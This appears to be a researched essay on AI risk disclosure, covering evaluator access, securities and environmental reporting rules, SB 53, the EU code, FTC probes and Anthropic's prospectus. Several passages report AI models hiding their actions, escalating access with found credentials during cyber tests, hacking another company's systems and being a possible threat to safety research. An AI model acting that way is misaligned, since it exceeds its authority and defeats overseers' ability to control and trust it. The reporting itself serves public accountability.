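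Apollo's rule about staff conversations is easier to justify. An employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and requiring formal confirmation helps avoid publishing gossip. But the requirement also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an embarrassing remark. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-level access in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations and let them in without being forced to. The November terms are clearly better than those in June, when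 OpenAI could approve or reject a whole post.

Money can also influence evaluators. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. In earlier evaluations, METR took no payment from developers but used free access to their models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, by contrast, is directly funding evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better, but neither yet existed.

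A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, while a small nonprofit with one big client might not be. But Accenture is the biggest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and sells AI services to other businesses. A harsh report on Claude could make that work awkward. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

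### A list of flaws and a secret weakness

Outsiders can sometimes check a company without inside access by using records it has published. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. In that ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been sent to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix.

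That figure is less impressive than the number of flaws found, which a company would normally advertise. It may also be unfair to Anthropic, because the maintainers have to write the fixes, many of them are probably short of time, and some may have repaired flaws that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. But the critic used Anthropic's own ledger, so anyone who suspects the criticism is unfair can check the same entries.

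In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

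The public couldn't check any of this and had to rely on governments. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. This confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, but a reader still can't tell how the agency reached its view or whether another cryptographer would agree.

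Secrecy is easy to defend here. Naming the algorithms would tell attackers where to look, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. People who run computer systems could also act on the warning without the details by switching to the newer standards. Both companies moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that they took the problem seriously.

The statement still left people uncertain. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, was safe. A bank would have wanted that detail on the first day, but it reached the public through a newspaper.

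### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

An evaluator who reads a company's records and publishes only a verdict asks the public to trust the evaluator instead of the company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that this isn't good enough. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore argues that evaluators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

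She gives three reasons. First, companies could learn enough about one another's safety work to copy it, which is hard now because sharing it privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about safety standards. Their incentives are different, since a catastrophe would hurt them too but they have much less to gain from fast progress. Third, other experts could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

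Cotra's last reason addresses a problem that independence rules can't solve, which is that an evaluator can own no shares, take no money and still do poor work. In criticizing the February risk report, METR made a specific factual claim, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had said only that the report was inadequate, Anthropic's defenders could have dismissed this as a matter of opinion.

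The case for secrecy is strongest when the evidence would help the wrong people. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The second reason deserves more suspicion, because a company can call almost anything embarrassing "commercially sensitive". But it isn't purely selfish, since people who worry that AI is advancing too fast have reason not to want one company's best methods to reach the others.

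These arguments conflicted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since competitors could probably learn how to speed up their research from a convincing account of how AI does it.

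Readers had particular reason to want the redacted evidence on this subject, because another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are, although some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

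Cotra's argument works better for some kinds of evidence than for others. A competitor that learns how Anthropic's monitoring failed can fix its own, which benefits the public, while one that learns how Anthropic trains models faster can speed up its own training. A company that wanted to take her advice could start with evidence about monitoring failures, though it would have to leave out details that would help someone evade the monitors.

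Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will insist on some redactions. She cites METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, as a good compromise. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its code or prompts. Cotra thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

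## What legal requirements to disclose change

METR and Apollo Research have inside access to Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to it. A law can require companies to publish information without their agreement, but legislators must decide how much to specify. They can name a subject and let each company choose its own words, or require every company to report a specific figure. American regulators have tried both approaches for decades, with rather different results.

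### Risk factors in annual reports

Since late 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share markets, has required most listed companies to include a section on "risk factors" in their annual reports. Companies already had to put one in a prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public. The section must cover what makes the shares risky, but the company picks the risks and writes the text. AI developers have much the same freedom in their system cards.

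John Campbell and four colleagues (2014) tested whether the new sections were useless, as critics had expected, by counting words about different kinds of risk in the first few years of reports. Companies that faced more risk beforehand wrote more about it, and they gave the most space to the kinds they were most exposed to. Investors also seem to have learned from the reports. When a company disclosed more risk than its circumstances would predict, its share price tended to fall around the filing and to fluctuate more afterwards. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less that others knew more than they did.

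Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu (2013) found that when a company added sentences about risk from one year to the next, its shares traded more and became more volatile, and analysts' revised forecasts spread further apart. Readers evidently noticed the additions, though heavier trading doesn't show that they understood them. *Lazy Prices*, a later paper, found that investors were slow to work out what changes in wording meant for profits.

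Kravet and Muslu found that investors reacted less to additions that set a company apart from others in its industry. This is a problem for defenders of the rule, because news about one company ought to be the most useful kind. Kravet and Muslu took the result as partial support for the complaint that much of what companies write about their own risks is boilerplate.

Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how specific the sections were. Their software counted names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money, then divided the total by the number of words. If Calder, the imaginary maker of an office assistant, wrote "Software faults could harm our reputation and results", the sentence would score zero. If it wrote "In March 2026, our assistant wiped shared backups at 14 Ohio hospitals, costing us $3 million", the sentence would have three specific items (a date, a place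 and a sum of money) in 16 words, or about 19 per hundred.

When risk sections were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to the reports, and analysts could better judge the company's risk. Part of this may come from the events themselves, since a company has more dates and sums to report after something has gone badly wrong. The software also doesn't distinguish important names from irrelevant ones. The result is still plausible, because readers can't estimate the risk from Calder's first sentence.

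Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, while becoming less specific and more repetitive, with more boilerplate. Risk factors were one of three subjects that accounted for nearly all the growth. In 2020 the SEC told companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of no more than two pages, and to move generic risks to the end.

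### How a warning protects the company

Companies have a legal reason to write long lists of vague warnings. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the outcome.

Suppose Calder forecasts that its sales will double, but hospitals then cancel their contracts over lost backups and shareholders sue. A court would probably dismiss the case if Calder had warned that faults in its assistant might destroy customers' data. If it had warned only about "general economic conditions", the case might go ahead, because courts expect a warning to relate to the business.

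Calder could be sued for leaving out a warning and loses almost nothing by adding one, so its list of warnings gets longer every year. It has no similar reason to say how likely each danger is. An estimate could turn out wrong, and shareholders' lawyers could quote it. As a result, readers see fifty dangers but can't tell which ones worry the managers.

Courts have held that a warning that something "may" happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court in California let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet over a flaw that had exposed users' data on the Google+ social network. In 2023, it allowed another against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of its users' data. Lawyers therefore have good reason to look for past incidents before they approve such a warning.

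Fear of lawsuits can also make disclosures more informative. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) compared annual reports from before and after the SEC made risk factors compulsory. While the section was voluntary, companies at high risk of being sued listed more dangers, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably than other companies. Their sections also revealed more about how risky the companies were. After the rule came in, the other companies caught up on the first three measures, and the difference in how much the sections revealed disappeared, which made the best reports harder to pick out.

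### A rule that fixes the measure

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies can describe their environmental records however they like in brochures, but the inventory requires factories above a certain size to report how many pounds of each of several hundred chemicals they release into air, water and land, or ship elsewhere as waste.

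The government published the first national figures in June 1989. James Hamilton (1995) examined whether they were news to reporters and investors. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about the releases of companies that reported more air pollution or shipped waste. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the figures came out. Investors had presumably known that chemical plants pollute, but not how much each company polluted.

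Some companies then polluted less. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. Monsanto's chief executive promised in 1988, before the national figures came out, to reduce the company's toxic air emissions by 90 per cent.

Because every factory fills in the same form, outsiders can combine the numbers to answer questions that no company has raised. In 2008, USA Today used the inventory and a government model of how pollution spreads to rank the air outside nearly 128,000 American schools. If a law made every maker of office assistants report how many files its product wrongly deletes per thousand jobs, a reporter could rank Calder and its competitors in an afternoon, even if Calder's own documents discussed biological weapons at length.

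Companies can also improve their reported figures without reducing the harm they do. Releases are counted by weight, regardless of toxicity. If a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of one chemical with 100 pounds of another that is 50 times as toxic, it reports a 90 per cent cut while the toxicity of its releases rises fivefold. Factories also don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount. Lori Bennear (2008) calculated that this threshold might explain as much as 40 per cent of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts, because factories that fell below it stopped reporting while still polluting.

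The law lets factories estimate their releases, which gives them further room to report flattering numbers. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always reflect large reported drops. An AI safety score would be even easier to game, because a developer can train a model on questions like those in the test. Outsiders would also have no independent check like the air monitors unless they could run their own tests.

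A common measure can increase disclosure even without a law behind it. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) studies American streetcar companies in the 1890s, when no rule required them to disclose their earnings. In March 1895 the financial newspaper *Commercial & Financial Chronicle* began a quarterly supplement that aimed to list every streetcar company in the country, including those that gave it no figures. About three-quarters of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first issue, and almost all did by the eighth, in November 1896. Among the companies that did not disclose at first, the stronger ones tended to start sooner.

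This is the unravelling that economists predict, although companies needed several issues of the supplement to learn how readers would react. Conditions were unusually favourable because earnings relative to capital explained 58% of the differences in how investors valued the companies' shares, and a company paid nothing to appear. Nobody has found an equally informative measure of an AI model's danger. But it would be easy to copy the supplement's practice of leaving a blank beside the name of each company that had not answered.

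### What California and Europe require

The main AI rules mostly list topics for companies to cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

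| | California's law | European code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks |
| What only officials get | Summaries of the risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
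| What the company may leave out in public | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| What happens on breach | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek | Under the AI Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

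SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. That gives a system card some of the legal weight of a company's financial accounts, though it still has no auditor. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is sensible because readers can't always guess even the subject of a redacted section. For example, one entry in the contents list of an Anthropic risk report reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

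The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of sales, while three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A company might fear the embarrassment of a California case more than the penalty, but the law would then work mainly through publicity.

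Both sets of rules also make some information public and reserve some for officials. Charnock and colleagues point out that the rules require some reporting on models that developers use internally, but don't settle what it should contain or how much the public should see. They suggest publishing short summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details through secure channels. That would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on officials who may lack the time or expertise to question what they receive. California exempts its confidential reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary of incidents, but outsiders may not learn much from it because so few companies are large enough for the law's main duties to apply.

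GovAI describes California's approach in SB 53 as an attempt to escape a dilemma. Legislators who write strict rules too early may lock in bad ones, but waiting leaves society unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. How well it does so depends on whether its definitions cover what goes wrong.

Legal disclosure requirements have already missed an important incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the law, SB 53, hadn't applied to a hack involving OpenAI. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer by a model counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another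 company's computers without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. The European code is broader on this point and calls for a report on serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a wider bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Late in 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a stronger bill. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as an attempt to set "speed limits" on AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

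Neither California nor the EU requires companies to list what they have changed when they revise a safety framework. In California, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the European code must send each update to the European Commission's AI Office. Zhu, who measured how many changes companies leave unannounced, argues that companies should have to publish what changed as well as why, because readers can't learn what changed from a justification alone. Calder could justify a new framework with the words "aligned our testing with current practice" and not mention that it had stopped counting deleted files.

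No fine under either set of rules seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Midas Project complained about OpenAI's missing risk assessments, but it can't sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can. The AI Office has had the power to fine these developers only since 2 August.

### Thirty-nine summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU supplies a template. This requirement has already produced enough documents to judge. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports an August count by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Excluding older models that have until 2027 to comply, the lab found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing, so about a third of the expected summaries either did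 not exist or were too well hidden to find.

The group graded 38 of them, and most got a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, although the archive changes with every new collection. No developer listed the websites it had crawled itself, though the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

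Some summaries were hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documents about its models. It published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AIAL acknowledges that Sol may not need its own if it is built on Luna. Google covered whole families of models in one document, whereas Anthropic and Mistral wrote a separate summary for each model, and these often showed important differences within a family. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

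These grades are preliminary and come from critics who want fuller disclosure, but the findings resemble those on annual reports. Companies published something because they were required to, but they still controlled how useful it was. The template does make the gaps easier to see. AIAL could point to an empty field for crawled websites because the EU had asked for them. Copyright holders, who need to know whether a company took their work, can now complain about a specific omission.

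### Whether liability makes companies less candid

In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Its inquiry into possible violations began that summer, and it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

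The FTC is using its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A deception case usually begins with something the company said. If Calder's card claims that its assistant "almost never" deletes files, investigators can compare the claim with Calder's records. If the card doesn't mention deletion, they have no such claim to check, although leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A cautious lawyer at Calder might therefore recommend making fewer definite claims. That would remove some false reassurance, but it could also remove the figures that outsiders most want to check.

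Research on shareholder lawsuits disagrees about how companies respond. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 suits over companies' disclosures and found no sign that the companies communicated better afterwards. If anything, they told investors less. But Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts, especially ones containing bad news, when legal changes made suits less likely, and issued more when suits became more likely.

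Both findings can be right. A company that fears a suit for hiding bad news has a reason to announce it early, while one that has just been sued over something it said will want to say less. The effect on AI companies may depend on which kind of case regulators bring first. Other companies will probably report incidents sooner if the FTC pursues one for concealing an incident, but they may write shorter accounts if the agency's main evidence is a company's own published account of an incident.

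Anthropic itself warned in the prospectus it filed in October that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). It also told investors that its position on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list almost every imaginable danger in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic has become less candid.

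The companies' behaviour after the subpoenas shows no obvious chilling effect. Both continued to give outside evaluators access, but those plans were already under way. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a chilling effect, because it would consist of tests that nobody ran and worries that staff discussed by phone instead of writing down.

Regulators can reduce this risk by treating people more leniently when they report their own mistakes. American pilots who unintentionally break an aviation rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to a confidential NASA programme within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could protect a company that promptly reported a break-in by a model during a test, but not one that hid the incident or ignored earlier ones.

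### Misaligned models in a prospectus and in risk reports

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, lets readers compare how one company describes the same danger to two audiences. Its risk factors section begins on page 26 and runs to about 69,800 words. That is more than four times the 15,600 words in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

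The law treats a prospectus more strictly than a system card. People who buy shares in the offering can generally sue the company over an important misstatement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't apply to initial public offerings, although courts have a similar doctrine. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a strong reason to be thorough.

Both the prospectus and Anthropic's risk reports discuss misalignment. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing. It explained why it didn't think this greatly increased the chance of serious harm, listed its precautions, and rated the risk very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company raised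 its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" in August.

Anthropic's prospectus mainly describes what could happen. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another about models that write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its safety research. If these models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". The warnings reported in the news included no risk rating or frequency, so investors couldn't tell from them whether Anthropic considered the danger remote or pressing.

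Some of the text is more concrete, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its models broke into systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". After the rulings against Alphabet and Facebook, a careful lawyer would insist on the words "have been" because they make clear that this has already happened.

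The prospectus also covers consequences that a safety researcher might not think about. Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills cites the company's admission that it needs to build the best models to succeed, and that their abilities could advance faster than its safety measures. Regulators and investors would both want to know this.

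Reviewers disagreed about how candid the document was, apparently because they were comparing it with different things. Mills, who compared it with other companies' filings, called it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's safety documents closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger quite a lot. He complained that Anthropic mentions the risk to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business difficulties. The sentence on extinction that ABC News quotes does begin "Concerns have been raised", and it doesn't give Anthropic's own view.

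Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harms only when they might cost Anthropic money. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all. He has an interest in promoting his register, but an investor document is bound to have this bias, because the law requires companies to disclose what could hurt the shares. The August risk report is broader. Its analysis of misalignment covers eight routes to catastrophe, two of which involve other AI companies and major governments, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on how its products harm everyone else, because it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' interests with those of other people it affects.

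Nobody can yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC in June and said it hadn't decided when to sell shares. If the IPO goes ahead, OpenAI will have to publish its own risk factors, and readers will be able to check whether two rival developers describe misalignment in nearly the same words. If they do, the wording probably reflects how securities lawyers write more than it reflects either company's models.

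## How to measure whether a disclosure widened or narrowed scrutiny

Legislators who require AI companies to publish risk documents presumably want outsiders to use them. To find out whether outsiders do, a researcher could count their tests or articles on each subject before and after a document appears. Nobody appears to have published such a count for AI, but a few AI studies come close, and researchers in ecology, politics, finance and health journalism have worked out most of the methods.

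### Volume, spread and overlap

In an invented example, a company called Calder releases a new version of its office assistant with a card. Outsiders run 50 tests of the assistant in the three months before the release and 160 in the three months after.

| Subject | Tests before | Tests after | Share before | Share after | Share of the card's pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 10 | 96 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
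| Cyberattack | 10 | 32 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Misleading users | 10 | 16 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Bias | 10 | 8 | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Deleting files | 10 | 8 | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The volume of scrutiny more than tripled. To measure its spread, let p be each subject's share of the tests. The effective number of subjects is

D = exp(−Σ p ln p).

Before the release, every share is 0.2 and D is 5. Afterwards, the five terms are about 0.31, 0.32, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 1.16, so D is about 3.2. Outsiders' tests are now as concentrated as if they were split equally among slightly more than three subjects.

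The sum inside the brackets is Shannon entropy, which many researchers report without taking the exponential. Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* why ecologists shouldn't. Most people would call a forest with sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as one with eight, but their entropies are 4 and 3 (in base 2). Ratios of entropies can be misleading. If Costa Rica and Indonesia each have 50 equally common bird species and share none of them, the average country has half the combined diversity. The ratio of entropies is 85%, which makes two completely different sets of birds look similar.

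Another common measure, the inverse Herfindahl index, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It gives 2.4 for Calder after the release, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest subject. *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It* (Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas, 2014) compared the usual measures on simulated and real political agendas. It favored those based on Shannon entropy and found the Herfindahl ones less sensitive. Sensitivity matters here because the subjects a company neglects are likely to be the small ones.

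Overlap measures how closely outsiders' priorities match the company's. A simple version compares the outsiders' share of tests on each subject with the card's share of pages on it, takes the smaller of the two, and adds up the results. Calder's overlap rises from 60% to 90%, where 100% would mean that outsiders divided their tests exactly as Calder divided its pages.

Calder could truthfully say that its card had widened scrutiny, and a critic could truthfully say that scrutiny had narrowed. Outsiders ran more tests in total and more on three of the five subjects, but they ran fewer on bias and deleted files, and the effective number of subjects fell from 5 to 3.2. A customer worried about lost backups cares about the eight tests of file deletion and gains nothing from the other 152. But a drop from ten tests to eight could easily be chance, so the critic would need data from more releases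 to show a real decline in those tests.

### The list of subjects can decide the answer

Suppose a researcher splits biological weapons into four kinds and finds the tests equally divided among them, both before and after the disclosure. The tests themselves are the same, but the effective number of subjects now rises from 6.6 to 7.3 instead of falling. Scrutiny appears to have widened only because the researcher divided the most popular subject more finely than the rest. Splitting every subject into equal halves would not have changed the direction of the result, since it doubles both figures.

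A researcher should fix the list of risk topics before counting how many receive scrutiny, and shouldn't take the list from the company's headings. If a risk document had ten sections on biology and one on everything else, a researcher who used its headings would count work concentrated on biology as scrutiny of many different topics.

Allaham and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of AI news by using seven categories that MIT researchers drew from 56 earlier lists of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and sorted them into these categories. On a sample that people had also sorted, it scored 0.90 out of 1 overall, but only 0.76 on the category that includes relying too much on AI. The published shares of articles add up to more than 100% because one article could appear in several categories, so a researcher would have to count harms instead of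 articles to calculate spread.

Sorting articles by how they frame a subject is harder than sorting them by subject. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two people labelled seven frames in news coverage. Their agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.74 in the first round and from 0.71 to 0.94 in the second. GPT scored 0.25 on the frame about global relations. A model that mislabels articles at a steady rate may still detect a change over time, but if it mislabels one subject more often after a card introduces new vocabulary, the errors could look like a change in coverage.

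*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that combines published evaluations of language models from different sources, which could supply much of the raw data for counting tests. But the system may count one benchmark twice or merge two into one, and it leaves out anything testers kept private. A raw count also gives a ten-minute experiment the same weight as one with tens of thousands of runs. Counting testers' hours or spending would be better, but few testers publish either.

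### What else changes on release day

A company usually publishes a card on the day it releases a model, and people would have tested the new model anyway. Suppose Northgate, Calder's competitor, releases a similar assistant that week without a card. Outside tests of Northgate's assistant rise from the same 50 to 120, split 60, 24, 12, 12 and 12 in the order of the table. Northgate's effective number of subjects falls from 5 to 3.9. If Calder's would also have fallen by 1.1 without a card, the card accounts for only 0.7 of Calder's fall of 1.8.

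By the same comparison, the card's estimated effect was a net increase of 40 tests: 36 more on biological weapons, eight more on cyberattack and four more on misleading users, but four fewer on bias and four fewer on deleted files. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one company's change from the other's.

The comparison works only if Calder's card has no effect on scrutiny of Northgate, which is doubtful in AI. After Anthropic described the blackmail test in its card for Claude Opus 4, researchers ran a version of it on several companies' models. Anyone who used those companies as a comparison group would have subtracted part of the effect they were trying to measure.

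Companies also write about topics that outsiders are already asking about. OpenAI put a flattery score in its GPT-5 card after users complained about GPT-4o. A researcher who found more outside tests of flattery that autumn couldn't attribute all of them to the card, because the complaints might have prompted both the tests and the score.

Companies that publish a lot also differ from those that don't. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found model cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models on Hugging Face, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Popular models also have longer cards. The popular cards that *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined closely averaged 1,129 words, and nearly all of them included code that a reader could try. Good documentation may attract users, but developers also take more trouble over models they expect people to use.

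Physicists have a rare measurement of how large this kind of self-selection can be. arXiv, the website where they post new papers, sends out a daily list of them in roughly the order they arrived. Authors who want the top place submit just after the afternoon deadline. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers listed first later had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down. For papers that were first by accident, because few people had rushed to submit that day, the advantage was 44%.

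Prominence on a single day therefore mattered for years, but much of the apparent benefit came from authors promoting their better papers. A company that opens its card with the finding it expects to interest people does something similar. Researchers also need to know where readers start. A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), reported that papers near the end of the list also did better than those in the middle, and that about 85% of computer scientists who used the website saw the list in reverse.

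### Separating the document from the model

When a model card comes out after the model, researchers can study the card's effect separately from the release's. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the preview, so a researcher could compare outside tests from the weeks before and after the card. Interest in any new model fades over those weeks, which would hide some of the card's effect. Google may also have finished the card because people were asking for it.

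Liang and colleagues added model cards to 42 already popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the cards, which averaged nearly 600 words. The team compared the models' weekly downloads three weeks before and three weeks after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models it left unchanged.

The 26 models in the first batch gained 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% for the comparison group. The 16 in the second batch, a week later, gained 29%, with a margin of error from 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group showed no clear change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving also fell within the second batch's three weeks and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday.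 With so few models, the safest reading is that a card may increase use.

Of existing AI studies, this is probably the closest to what a study of scrutiny would need, because the document changed while the model stayed the same. But downloads don't show whether anyone tested the model, since someone who downloads it because its card includes working code may never look for a fault in it. Researchers could easily repeat the study with cards that stress different subjects and measure a different outcome, such as the number of faults users report.

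New laws allow another comparison because they reach companies at different times. A researcher could track scrutiny of the large developers covered by California's main duties and compare it with scrutiny of slightly smaller ones. Financial researchers made a similar comparison as automated news articles gradually spread, and found that trading in a company's shares rose by about 11% once the articles covered it. But they had many companies to compare, while the California law covers only a few, and several of those were already publishing cards.

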